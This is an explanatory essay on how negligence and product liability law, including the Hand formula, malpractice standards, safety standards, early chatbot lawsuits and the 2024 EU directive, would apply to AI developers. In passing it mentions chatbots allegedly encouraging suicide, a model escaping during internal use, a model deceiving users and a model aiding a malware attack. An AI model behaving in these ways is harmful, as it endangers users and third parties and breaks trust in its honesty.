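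A court does not always need the probability. If the filter cost only $1 million, leaving it out would be negligent in every row of the table, so the experts' disagreement would not matter. The tugs' radios were a similar case. Hand knew that a receiver cost little and that forecasts were valuable, and he did no arithmetic in his 1932 decision. Two years after *Carroll Towing*, he conceded in *Moisan v. Loftus* that the cost of care is the only one of the three factors that can ever be quantified, and that often even it cannot. The test works well for cheap precautions that a developer skipped, but it helps much less with expensive ones, such as delaying a release for six months or not releasing a model at all.

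Custom can partly fill this gap. If several developers pay for a $20 million filter, that is some evidence that people with inside knowledge think the risk justifies the expense. Leaving the filter out is weaker evidence that the risk is small, since a developer may also omit it because outsiders would bear most of the damage.

### Disputes about the Hand test

The test adds up costs and losses across everyone affected, which some lawyers dispute. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, an article in the *California Law Review*, defends comparing them person by person. In its example, Calles sued over a lighter without child protection. She argued that protection would cost each buyer only cents, while a buyer with children faced an expected loss orders of magnitude larger.

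This way of counting can change the answer for AI. Suppose 100 million users share the $20 million cost of the filter, so that each pays 20 cents a year, and ten million businesses could fall victim to the worm. In the last row of the table, the filter is worth 30 cents a year to each business. The total benefit is $3 million, far below the total cost, but each business gains more than each user pays. This result depends on how many users happen to share the cost, which seems a strange basis for calling a developer careless. Some people will still think the comparison shows that a tiny inconvenience to users should not outweigh a business's safety.

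Weil accepts the test's economic aim but argues that the test fails to achieve it. Courts make mistakes, and companies allow for them when deciding how much to spend on safety. In his example, a $900 precaution would cut the risk of a $100,000 injury by one percentage point, a benefit worth $1,000. A company that considers only its own finances will take the precaution only if it expects a court to hold it liable more than 90% of the time when the injury occurs. Weil doubts that courts are that accurate. If their errors are small on average, companies have a reason to spend slightly too much on care to avoid liability, but if the errors are large, companies spend too little. Because estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ so widely, underspending seems more likely here.

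Another weakness is that courts apply the Hand test to precautions and seldom to the activity itself. They ask whether a driver was careful, not whether the trip was worth making or whether a compact car would have done instead of a heavy SUV, which is more likely to kill a pedestrian. Weil calls the choice of vehicle a choice of "mode". A developer makes a similar choice when it decides whether to publish a model's weights or offer the model only through its own servers. A court could in principle apply the Hand test to that decision, but it would have to put a value on everything people might do with open weights. If it declined to try, the developer would have to answer only for how carefully it published them.

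In the English case *Bolton v. Stone*, a woman outside her home was hit by a ball from a cricket ground. Lord Reid, as Weil recounts, was willing to consider how likely and how serious such an accident was, but not how difficult it would be to prevent. He thought people should not play cricket on a ground if they could not do so without creating a substantial risk. He still decided for the defendants because he thought the risk was extremely small. His approach is close to the strict reading of the *Kalkar* decision, under which cost never counts but neighbours have to accept a residual risk. Courts following this approach don't have to weigh the cost of precautions, but they must still estimate the probability of harm and decide when a risk becomes substantial.

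### When an industry's custom deserves trust

Some scholars think that courts should defer to custom more often than *The T.J. Hooper* suggests. Richard Epstein made this kind of argument in a well-known 1992 article on the history of the case. The economic reasoning starts from trades in which the possible victims are also the customers. Weil, who does not himself argue for deferring to custom, describes how such a market can work. A hotel known for bedbugs has to charge less, so its owner profits from getting rid of them whenever this costs less than guests would pay to avoid them. Workers likewise demand higher wages for dangerous jobs. If customers understand the risks and can go elsewhere, the precautions that become customary will be roughly the ones worth paying for. A jury sees one badly injured person but not the future customers who would pay for extra precautions, and if it demands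 more than custom does, it forces those customers to buy protection they did not want.

This argument has some force against *The T.J. Hooper* itself. The barge owner had hired the tugs under a contract and could have paid extra for a tug with a good radio. The coal owners had a contract with the barge owner. None of them were strangers, as a pedestrian is to a driver. If these experienced businesses did not insist on receivers, perhaps receivers were not worth the extra cost. A possible answer is that customers assumed they were getting a radio anyway, because most masters already carried their own sets.

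The argument is weaker where customers cannot see what they are buying. Ordinary glass and safety glass looked the same to Trimarco and his wife, who assumed they had safety glass. Tenants will not pay more rent for a difference they cannot see. Chatbot users cannot see most safety measures either, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model may not be able to judge them much better unless it can test the model itself.

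The argument fails completely for strangers. The cold-storage company in the malware example never bought anything from the developer and had no way to pay it for a filter. The filter costs the developer and its users $20 million, but the $30 million it saves goes to outsiders, so neither the developer nor its users have any reason to pay for it. A developer that installs it alone may also lose customers to a rival whose model answers faster. Every developer might therefore leave the filter out, even if all of them agreed that it was worth having. Their custom would then reflect what suits the industry and its customers but not the victims' losses.

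Treating that custom as the legal standard would make the problem permanent. Developers that followed it would never pay damages, so the threat of lawsuits would give them no reason to improve it. This is the best argument for applying Hand's rule to frontier AI, where the most serious harms people fear would fall largely on strangers. Custom deserves more weight in disputes between a developer and a large business customer, for example over how quickly the developer should restore a failed service. Both sides can understand and price that risk.

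### The different rule for doctors

Courts defer much more to doctors. In medical malpractice cases, as Hurwitz and Lu note, they look to the standard practices of the professional community. A doctor who follows those practices will normally win, whereas a tug owner who does what other tug owners do may still lose.

English law states this rule in a form especially favourable to defendants. John Bolam received electroconvulsive therapy at a London hospital in the 1950s. The doctor gave him no relaxant drug and did not restrain him, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use relaxants. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957) the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.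 This test is easier to meet than Germany's accepted rules of technology, under which a builder needs the support of most of the profession.

Forty years later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set a limit. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a doctor had failed to attend a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties, who then suffered a cardiac arrest and brain damage. The hospital admitted that she should have come. The remaining dispute was whether she would have been negligent if she had come but not put a tube into his windpipe, and the experts disagreed. The Lords said that a judge need not accept an expert opinion that has no logical basis, and should check that the experts have weighed the risks against the benefits. But they added that a judge would rarely be entitled to reject the views of competent experts, and they ruled for the hospital.

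*Bolitho* is a useful compromise for technical fields because the judge does not have to work out the best treatment, but experts must be able to justify the profession's practice. Suppose every developer tested its models for dangerous abilities only shortly before public release, although its own staff had been using them for months. A court applying *Bolitho* could ask a developer's experts why the models did not need testing before staff used them. If their only answer was that every developer does the same, the practice would be no defence.

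The best-known American exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), from the Washington Supreme Court. Barbara Helling had seen two eye doctors for years and lost much of her sight to glaucoma, which they diagnosed when she was 32. A pressure test would have revealed it earlier, but the profession did not routinely test patients under 40 because only about one in 25,000 has the disease. The court still held the doctors negligent as a matter of law. It called the test simple, inexpensive and harmless, and quoted Holmes and Hand in support.

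The *Helling* decision looks less obvious after adding up the cost of testing, which the judges did not do. If each test cost $10, an invented figure, testing 25,000 patients once would cost $250,000 and find about one case. That may be a good price for saving someone's sight, but patients would need repeated tests, and false alarms would lead to further examinations and unnecessary treatment. The profession may have had sound reasons for its custom that a court looking at one blind patient could easily miss. Washington's legislature passed a statute in 1975 to restore the professional standard, but the state's supreme court later held that the *Helling* rule had survived it. Courts in other states have mostly not followed the decision.

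### A malpractice standard for AI developers

AI developers might argue that courts should defer to them as they do to doctors. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Bryan Choi argues that judges defer to a profession when they have good reason to distrust a jury's instincts, because terrible outcomes can follow even when the defendant does everything right. He doesn't think the deference comes from degrees, licences and codes of ethics, since courts already deferred to doctors before medicine had these things in their modern form.

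He turns this into three criteria. The work must involve so much uncertainty that practitioners need room for judgement. Some serious harm must be statistically unavoidable, because the science does not allow precise control. Practitioners must also provide an essential service to society, even though their customary practices sometimes cause harm.

Choi finds that AI development meets the first two criteria. Much of neural network training is routine or follows established mathematics, but an important part depends on judgement and on customs that developers have learned by trial and error. Competent developers also produce models that sometimes cause harm. He finds that AI development fails the last criterion because developers do not yet perform an essential service. He therefore prefers strict liability for now and expects courts to face the choice between the two negligence standards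 once AI is part of everyday life, a delay that was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now.

The choice between an ordinary and a professional standard of care would make a large practical difference. Crootof's Jotwell review considers a lawsuit against OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT helped to cause. OpenAI could hardly deny that it had foreseen the main dangers, because it described them in a March 2023 publication. Under the ordinary standard, a jury could find that its countermeasures were inadequate or that it should not have released the system so widely. Under a professional standard, OpenAI could argue credibly that it did far more than most comparable companies and therefore more than custom required. Choi sees an advantage in the professional standard for people who want better practice, because courts would enforce the AI community's customs and so give its ethical principles legal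 force. That would help against a developer that fell below its peers, but not against a danger that all of them neglected.

Crootof also objects that Choi's criteria are vague, since it is unclear how much uncertainty is "substantial" or when a service becomes "essential". Negligence law uses many such words, but juries usually apply them to one set of facts at a time. A judge, however, chooses the standard of care, and that choice can become a precedent that later courts find hard to change. A court that granted developers a professional standard in an early case about poor financial advice might bind later courts in a case about a cyberattack.

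Choi's first two criteria also seem to support his conclusion less than he suggests. Uncertainty and unavoidable accidents are good reasons for a jury to hear experts and beware of hindsight, but an ordinary negligence trial can allow for both. The medical rule has another justification that frontier AI lacks. The person a medical treatment endangers is usually the patient, and many doctors have formed their customs over many years by seeing which patients recover. A handful of competing companies form the customs of frontier AI, and the people at risk include many who never agreed to use their products.

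Courts could apply different standards to different parts of a developer's work. Crootof points out in Jotwell that courts sometimes judge even medical work by ordinary care, for instance when a pharmacist accidentally fills a prescription with the wrong drug. They could defer to expert practice on how to balance a model's training data, where engineers have to rely on experience and a jury has little to contribute. But failing to switch on a filter that the developer had already built and tested is much closer to the pharmacist's mistake, and courts could judge it by ordinary care.

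## How written standards and company policies work as evidence

Industry custom can be hard to prove. In the tugboat case, two judges read the same evidence and disagreed about whether carrying a radio was customary. A written technical standard is easier to prove, because a lawyer can hand it to the jury and ask whether the company followed it. But compliance is almost never conclusive, and Hurwitz and Lu found that American courts rarely treat non-compliance alone as proof of fault.

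They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for reported decisions with phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", and kept 107 that discussed standards in a relevant way. The sample is not representative because most lawsuits end without a published opinion, so the survey is better evidence of what judges let juries hear than of what persuades juries. After summarising the cases and outlining two parts of the article, they had ChatGPT 5.2 Pro look for further patterns and write a first draft of those parts. They asked the model to check for invented citations, but one footnote in the published version still merges two different cases. They present their results as questions that judges tend to ask, not as rules. The general finding is credible because it fits a century of earlier decisions, including those of Holmes and Hand, but their description of any single case deserves more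 caution.

### What judges ask about a standard

How relevant a standard is depends on the legal theory behind the claim. *Church Insurance v. Trippe*, a federal case in New York, distinguished claims about a product's design from claims that one item left the factory with a flaw. Standards can help show whether a design was reasonably safe, but they are largely irrelevant to a flaw in one item, because the jury only has to compare that item with the maker's own design. Complaints about AI models will usually concern design, since every user of a model gets the same weights.

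Judges also consider what a standard is offered to prove. In *Herrera v. Sherrill*, the court allowed testimony that a company had advertised compliance with the standards of ASTM, a standards organisation, without testing for it. The testimony concerned the company's honesty as well as its care. A developer that advertises its adherence to a voluntary framework could face the same criticism.

Who wrote the standard can matter too. In *Fayerweather v. Menard*, a Wisconsin court noted that American National Standards Institute (ANSI) standards were meant for voluntary use, and that there was some doubt whether the responsible committee represented a broad cross-section of interests. Lawyers could raise a similar doubt about an AI standard written mainly by developers' employees.

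A standard may also be written for someone other than the person whose conduct is in dispute. In *Whyte v. Stanley Works*, the defendant wanted to use an engineering standard for hammers to argue that the user had misused the tool in an unforeseeable way. The Ohio court excluded the standard because jurors might have thought it bound the user. Many AI standards are written for one type of company, such as the developer or the business that deploys the model, but a victim will often sue both. Hurwitz and Lu therefore expect many disputes about whom a standard covers.

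A standard published after a product was made has limited use as evidence. In *Fillingane v. Siemens*, a Mississippi court held that an electrical engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. But a later standard can show that a safer design was possible, and in *Sappington v. Skyjack* a federal appeals court allowed an expert to use one for this purpose. The same distinction would apply to a safeguard that a developer adds to its model after an accident.

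Many of the disputes are about expert testimony. American judges can exclude an expert whose method is unreliable, and a standard is a convenient way to test the method. In *Jackson v. E-Z-GO*, the judge excluded an expert's opinion about warnings because the expert had mentioned a safety standard without applying it. The standard does not always have to fit exactly. Another court let an expert rely on "equivalent" standards and left the jury to decide how much weight to give them. An expert on AI security could rely on general cybersecurity standards, but would have to explain why they suit a language model.

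### When a statute sets the standard

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, violating a statute that requires a safety precaution can by itself establish breach. The legislature must have meant the statute to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred. The usual example is a law requiring headlights at night. The victim must still prove that the violation caused the injury.

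Courts are less willing to use a statute this way if it does not prescribe specific conduct. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient sued an unlicensed practitioner for negligent treatment. New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not prove negligence, because the violation had to be logically connected to the careless act. A frontier developer that failed to publish the safety framework that California law requires could use the same argument, because the missing document would not show that its safeguards were poor. A law requiring a particular filter would help victims far more.

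Breaking a statute usually helps the victim's case much more than obeying it helps the company's defence. Legislators write general rules in advance, while a company may know of a danger they never considered. Courts therefore treat statutory requirements as a minimum, and a jury can find that a careful company would have done more. Legislatures can change this by making compliance a defence, as Michigan did for approved drugs, but courts rarely do so on their own.

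Federal law can also pre-empt a state-law claim, meaning that it blocks the claim entirely. Congress may provide for this expressly, as it did for certain medical devices, or courts may infer it, for example where a lawsuit would frustrate the purpose of a federal rule. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Honda should have installed an airbag, because the federal government had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety restraints. Detailed federal regulation alone does not pre-empt a claim. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let a patient sue a drug company over its warnings even though a federal agency regulated the label.

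The difference would matter a lot for AI. If a federal agency wanted to encourage experimentation and let developers choose among approved safeguards, the developers could cite *Geier* against anyone who argued that they should have chosen a different one. Their pre-emption argument would be much weaker if the agency set only a minimum, and voluntary guidance does not pre-empt state law.

### Compliance evidence in strict liability

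In a negligence case, the jury will normally hear evidence that a company followed industry standards. In strict product liability cases, where the question is whether the product was defective, states differ on whether to admit this evidence.

In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), a strict liability case, Pennsylvania's supreme court did not let a manufacturer use compliance with regulations or industry standards to show that its design was safe. The judges reasoned that such evidence "does not prove any characteristic of the product" and draws attention to the manufacturer's conduct instead. A victim in Pennsylvania may therefore do better to drop a negligence claim and sue only in strict liability, so that the jury does not hear about the company's compliance.

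California's supreme court took a middle position in *Kim v. Toyota* (2018). Courts may admit evidence of industry custom for a limited purpose, such as showing whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost, but the manufacturer may not use it to argue that it was careful. This seems the more practical approach for AI, because a jury can hardly judge whether a safer model was possible without knowing what other developers have built. The risk is that jurors will treat the evidence as proof of care anyway. Both rules matter only if courts treat AI models as products, which remains unsettled.

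### Applying this to AI standards

Suppose the developer that left out a filter in the malware example wants to show the jury two documents. The first records its use of the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. The second is a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work.

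Both would be relevant evidence of care, but neither concerns the safety of a particular model. NIST tells organisations to apply its framework to suit their needs and resources, so a developer can claim to follow it while doing little. The certificate would show that the developer had a procedure for making decisions about risk. The cold-storage company could accept this and still argue that leaving out the filter was a bad decision. Hurwitz and Lu add that these standards are too new to contain much accumulated experience, which gives an industry's custom most of its value as evidence.

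The cold-storage company may find better evidence in the developer's own safety framework. Suppose the framework promises a malware filter for any model that passes a certain test of hacking ability, and this model passed. The developer cannot easily argue that the framework was meant for someone else, came too late or required the impossible. Courts treat internal rules as relevant but not decisive, and a company breaking its own safety rule can be evidence of negligence if it increases the danger. In *Negligence & AI*, Och, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, warns that victims may argue that such promises are a duty the company imposed on itself. She advises companies to keep writing policies, but to make them realistic and carry them out.

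A written promise does not automatically create a duty to strangers. In litigation over Syngenta's genetically modified corn, a federal court rejected a claim that the company had assumed a duty by undertaking to follow an industry policy. Courts usually require proof that someone relied on the promise or that it increased the risk. AI developers promised governments that they would guard against models behaving in seriously harmful ways, and governments may have held back regulation as a result. Ramakrishnan thinks this is one reason for courts to go further and recognise a duty to victims who never heard of the promise. A weakness of this argument is that it burdens only developers that made such promises.

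Safety frameworks have the same problem. Victims can more easily show that a company broke a precise commitment than a vague one, so if courts look mainly at what each company promised, its lawyers will prefer vague wording. Courts can reduce this incentive by also comparing a company with its peers, so that one that promised little has to explain why others promised more.

### Do voluntary standards already have legal force?

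Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) claim in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through negligence law. They start from the rule in *The T.J. Hooper* that courts require reasonable practice, even when it is uncommon. Because NIST consulted widely on its framework, they presume a court would find its recommendations reasonable. In its 2024 supplement on generative AI, NIST suggests having a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Many frontier developers appeared to have no such plan, so Kierans and colleagues conclude that these companies may already be in breach.

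This claim goes further than the cases Hurwitz and Lu collected, in which courts use voluntary standards as evidence and decide for themselves what is reasonable. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that such standards are "not automatically binding". They also call a halting plan the accepted standard of practice, yet report that many developers lack one. The claim therefore has to rest on the plan being reasonable, and NIST's suggestion is only one argument for that.

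Proving causation is a further obstacle. Kierans and colleagues write that a company without a plan would be liable for the resulting damage, but a victim would have to show that a plan would have stopped the release of the model that caused it. If the company's managers had judged the model's risks acceptable, they would have released it either way.

A more modest version of the argument is still strong. A halting plan takes little work to write, NIST has recommended one since 2024, and eight of the twelve companies in METR's comparison had stated conditions for halting development by December 2025. A developer without a plan could hardly say that nobody had thought of it or that it was impractical. A voluntary standard may be almost as useful to a victim as a binding one when the precaution is this cheap, but if the precaution is expensive, the developer can answer that NIST left companies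 free to weigh the cost.

### The first AI lawsuits

*Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance software, shows that a standard may do little for a defendant even when the jury hears about it. Tesla wanted to cite SAE J3016, an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into levels. Its system was at Level 2, meaning the driver must supervise at all times. The victims' lawyers called this evidence unfairly prejudicial, but the judge allowed it. In August 2025 the jury nevertheless ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million. Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can say how much the standard counted. One likely difficulty is that J3016 specifies who should watch the road but doesn't cover whether Tesla did enough to keep drivers watching. The victims' lead lawyer argued that the name "Autopilot" itself misled people.

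The best-known chatbot case ended before a court ruled on standards. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, who had formed a relationship with an AI companion. In May 2025 a federal judge let the main claims proceed, refusing at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle this case and four related ones on undisclosed terms. Other developers therefore did not learn which safeguards the law required, though the prospect of similar suits may lead them to add some.

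Ramakrishnan lists ten suits brought against OpenAI between August and December 2025, most of them over suicides or other deaths. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of a teenage boy alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself, and that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to a week so that it could launch GPT-4o a day before a Google release. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that it had tested the model thoroughly, including "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health", and that a published scorecard showed the model had passed. "State-of-the-art" could mean the best tests available or only the usual ones.

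Both sides in *Raine* rely on OpenAI's own procedures. The family measures the company against the testing it had planned, and the company points to its own published results. This is to be expected in a field with few external standards, and it gives the developer considerable influence over the evidence. Test results are persuasive only if the tests covered the danger that arose, such as long conversations with a suicidal teenager. An independent expert would have to check this before the jury could give a passing result much weight.

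### Why Ramakrishnan still prefers negligence

A negligence claim needs this evidence because the victim must show what a careful developer would have done. Ramakrishnan still defends negligence, partly because it covers more than product liability, which generally concerns products that someone has sold or distributed. Negligence also covers a model that escapes during internal use and weights stolen from a careless developer.

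If Weil is right that negligence law seldom examines the activity itself, negligence law cannot deal with behaviour that no known precaution would prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model capable of such behaviour can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. A developer that said so would be admitting that it released a model it could not control. His reply works well for extreme cases like such a drug, but it is less convincing for a model with large benefits and a small chance of catastrophe, where a court may not want to question the decision to release.

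He also argues that when a catastrophe would bankrupt a developer, the developer gains little from extra precautions under strict liability, but under negligence those precautions might save it from liability. He imagines a developer with assets of $5 billion, a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion, and three safety programmes. The table adds each programme's cost to the developer's own expected loss, assuming that courts make no mistakes and the developer can lose only its assets.

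| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total if always liable | Total if the court requires the advanced programme | Total if the court requires the comprehensive programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

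Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme. Negligence leads to a better result if courts require the advanced programme, because the developer saves $10 million by complying. But the comprehensive programme is best for society, since it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents a further $800 million of expected damage. If courts require it, a purely self-interested developer chooses the basic programme again, because risking bankruptcy is cheaper than complying. The figures therefore support negligence over strict liability only when the required precautions are fairly cheap compared with what the developer has to lose. For the worst dangers, they support his other conclusion, that regulators have to act before the harm occurs.

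### The malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan proposes that a plain malfunction should be enough to let a jury decide whether the developer breached its duty of care. The proposal extends *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an old doctrine for accidents that ordinarily happen only when someone has been negligent. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care. Standards would then matter mostly to the defence, since the developer would need its test records and certificates to explain what it had done.

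Much depends on what counts as a malfunction. He suggests several definitions, including behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, and behaviour that violates clear expectations of safety. A chatbot that urges a user to commit suicide fits both. The malware example is harder because the model did what a criminal asked. If the developer had meant the model to refuse, the example might fit another of his definitions, behaviour contrary to the developer's own specific intentions. That definition alone would favour developers that set low standards for their models, so he also includes intentions that a careful developer would have had.

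One objection is that victims who can rely on the malfunction alone will stop investigating what went wrong inside the company, which is how dangerous products in other industries have been exposed. Ramakrishnan answers that it is unfair to make someone with a good claim pay for an inquiry that mainly benefits others. Victims also still have a reason to investigate, because proof of serious misconduct can bring punitive damages. The allegations in *Raine* about hurried testing suggest this incentive is working.

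### Whether keeping records is safe for the company

If a developer tests for a danger and finds it, the results may help a victim prove causation and show that the company knew of the risk. This is one reason Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages investigation and disclosure. Switching to strict liability would not solve the problem, because evidence of bad conduct would still increase the damages.

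Kierans and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that thorough records reduce a responsible company's legal exposure. They cite research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that well-documented governance can lower liability and make insurance easier to obtain. But regulators require nuclear operators to keep records anyway, so operators cannot choose to remain ignorant.

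Each side is probably right about different companies. Records help a developer that fixed the problems it found and hurt one that released the model without fixing them. A developer does not know before testing which it will be. If it expects any fix to be easy, it has good reason to test. If a fix might delay its most valuable model for months, its lawyers may prefer that nobody write the danger down, and these are the dangers outsiders most need to know about.

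Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that harms someone and fails to take reasonable steps to discover and report the incident. They could also impose extra damages after a catastrophe if the developer had left out a concrete precaution that a comparable company used and that would plausibly have prevented the harm. The second proposal would make the best practice of any comparable developer nearly compulsory, even before a standards body wrote it down. It might also make developers reluctant to tell one another about new safeguards, since each announcement would raise the standard expected of everyone else. Ramakrishnan doubts that these liability changes could fully solve the problem.

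## Product liability and the state of scientific knowledge

In European product liability law, a developer gains less by not investigating its products. A person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This development-risk defence depends on what people could have found out, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. From 9 December 2026, EU law expressly applies these rules to software, including AI models.

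German courts had begun to shift the burden of proof by 1968. In a case that year, a vet inoculated a farmer's chickens against fowl pest with infected vaccine, and the flock caught the disease. According to the case notes in the University of Texas School of Law's *Tort Law — Product Liability (Produkthaftung)*, the judges refused to introduce strict liability but required the vaccine's manufacturer to prove it was not at fault. A 1985 European directive went further and made manufacturers liable without fault. Germany adopted it in the 1989 Product Liability Act but left ordinary tort law in place, so injured people often sue on both grounds.

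### The airbag judgment

In April 2003, two side airbags in a BMW went off without a collision. The driver said he had hit a pothole or swerved onto the unpaved verge, that the airbags injured his carotid artery, and that he then suffered a stroke. According to the appeal court in Jena, hard blows to the underside of the car had caused vibrations very similar to those of a crash. An expert explained that ultrasonic sensors around the car could have checked whether anything had touched it. But the court rejected the claim because it considered such systems elaborate, expensive and beyond the state of technology.

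Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH), overturned this decision in *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009), case VI ZR 107/08. It held that a manufacturer must take the design measures that are objectively necessary to avoid a danger and reasonable to expect of it. Necessary measures are those that the newest state of science and technology makes possible when the product goes on the market. The judges warned against equating this standard with usual industry practice, which may lag behind technical development. The judges suspected that the appeal court had made this mistake, because a technically possible measure cannot lie beyond the state of science and technology. Learned Hand wrote something very similar about industry practice in a 1932 case on tugboats. Spitzer (2010), in *Haftung des Autoherstellers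 für eine „brandgefährliche“ Standheizung*, reports the BGH's test in almost the same words from an Austrian case about a car heater that caught fire.

The BGH used the name of the highest German level, but its definition of a possible measure requires less of manufacturers than the name suggests. A measure counts as possible only if established expert knowledge provides a solution that works in practice, which normally means that a safer design is ready for series production. A manufacturer need not adopt ideas that exist only on the drawing board or are still in trials. For precautions, this standard is closer to the middle level, the state of technology.

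The court also treated production costs, consumers' habits, the sales prospects of the altered product and the relation between costs and benefits as relevant, and compared this approach with the risk-utility test in American law. But it required more of manufacturers as the danger increased, and the most when life and health were at stake. The appeal court could therefore have found the sensors too expensive, but only after establishing what they cost and how much they would help. An AI developer could likewise argue that a safeguard slows its model too much, which would be a reasonable argument if the safeguard prevented lost files but a weak one if it prevented deaths.

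If no available measure removes the danger, a court must weigh the risk against the product's benefits and decide whether the manufacturer should have sold it at all. The usual reading of the *Kalkar* decision is stricter and allows no such weighing. Even when the manufacturer may sell the product, it must warn users, and where health is at risk, a serious suspicion of harm is enough to require a warning.

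The same reasoning explains why meeting a DIN standard is not a full defence, although no DIN standard was in dispute. DIN standards generally reflect only the accepted rules of technology, whereas a manufacturer has to use any better design that is ready and affordable. A committee may also have written the standard years earlier, or without the relevant danger in mind. Product liability law exempts a manufacturer if mandatory legal rules caused the defect, but DIN standards are normally voluntary.

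### Undiscoverable dangers and unavoidable ones

In 1990 a bottle of mineral water exploded and permanently damaged the sight in a nine-year-old girl's left eye. The bottler had inspected the refilled bottle visually and by machine and tested it under pressure. The lower court believed that a hairline crack had caused the explosion and that no inspection could reliably find such cracks, so it accepted the development-risk defence.

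The BGH (1995) rejected the bottler's defence. Customers expect a bottle to be free of cracks that could make it explode, even if nobody can find every crack. The defence covers only dangers in a product's design that no available method could reveal when the product went on the market. The trade had long known that refillable bottles could explode, so the bottler could not rely on the defence just because it could not tell which bottle would explode next.

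The bottler therefore had to pay for the girl's financial losses. Compensation for pain and suffering then still required fault, so the lower court had to reconsider that part of her claim, including how well the bottles were inspected. At 15,000 bottles an hour, the inspectors had to check about four bottles a second for damage, dirt, correct filling and labels.

The distinction between undiscoverable and unavoidable dangers matters for language models because developers know that their models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, but cannot predict which answers will be wrong. A developer sued over a false medical answer is in much the same position as the bottler and could not plausibly use the defence. But the injured person would first have to show that the model was defective. Although the public is entitled to expect every bottle to be sound, it is much less clear that it may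 expect every answer from a chatbot to be right, especially if the developer says that some will be wrong.

Two years after the bottle case, the EU's Court of Justice considered whose knowledge counts, in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95). The British statute defined the defence by what a producer of similar products might be expected to discover. The European Commission objected that this would turn strict liability back into negligence, because a producer could escape liability by being as well informed as its competitors. The court dismissed the Commission's case because nothing showed that British judges would read the statute that way. But it held that the test is the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible when the product went on the market, regardless of industry practice, and that the law presumes the producer has that knowledge.

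Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, used two examples to explain when research is accessible to a manufacturer. A manufacturer should know of an American researcher's study in an international English-language journal, but perhaps not of a study from Manchuria published only in a local Chinese-language journal. Machine translation has made the Manchurian example seem dated, and AI researchers mostly publish in English and online anyway. Tesauro also thought that a single researcher's warning could make a danger foreseeable even if most experts disagreed.

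The airbag case shows how narrow the development risk defence is. The appeal court had accepted that BMW first learned of the problem in August 2000, from a research report on 692 accidents with suspected airbag faults. The BGH held that it matters only whether the knowledge was objectively available, not when BMW acquired it. The relevant knowledge is also that of the design's general danger, which BMW already had. In 1999 it had recalled the previous model because its side airbags could misfire. It then changed the software and believed that it had solved the problem, but the court ruled that such a mistaken belief does not support the defence. Likewise, an AI developer that found one model deceiving its users, and wrongly believed that it had trained the deception out of the next, could not call the remaining deception a development risk.

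Under German product liability law, a manufacturer must therefore keep up with the latest science on what could go wrong, but it usually has to install only precautions that already work at a reasonable cost.

### What the 2024 directive covers

The EU (2024) adopted Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on 23 October 2024. It replaces the 1985 product liability rules for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original cutoff was 9 December, which would have left products launched that day under neither directive, so the EU (2026) corrected it in May 2026. Models on the EU market by 8 December 2026 stay under the old rules unless a later change is substantial enough to make them new products.

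Article 4 settles that software is a product, whether it runs on the user's device or the maker's servers. The recitals (the explanatory introduction) treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian who builds such software, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify, because the business context probably matters more than the price. The same doubt applies to model weights that a company publishes to attract customers.

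Information as such is not a product. In a 2021 case against the Austrian newspaper publisher Krone, the Court of Justice held that product liability did not cover a harmful mistake in a health column, which told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A chatbot's bad advice seems different, because the newspaper only carried the columnist's text, whereas the model generates its answers and a fault in the model can make them dangerous. A developer may still argue that the two are alike, and no court has settled the point under the new directive.

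Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. The directive does not cover damage to the defective product itself or to property used exclusively for work. Purely economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. The cold-storage company in the malware example would get nothing, because it is a company and its freezers are business property.

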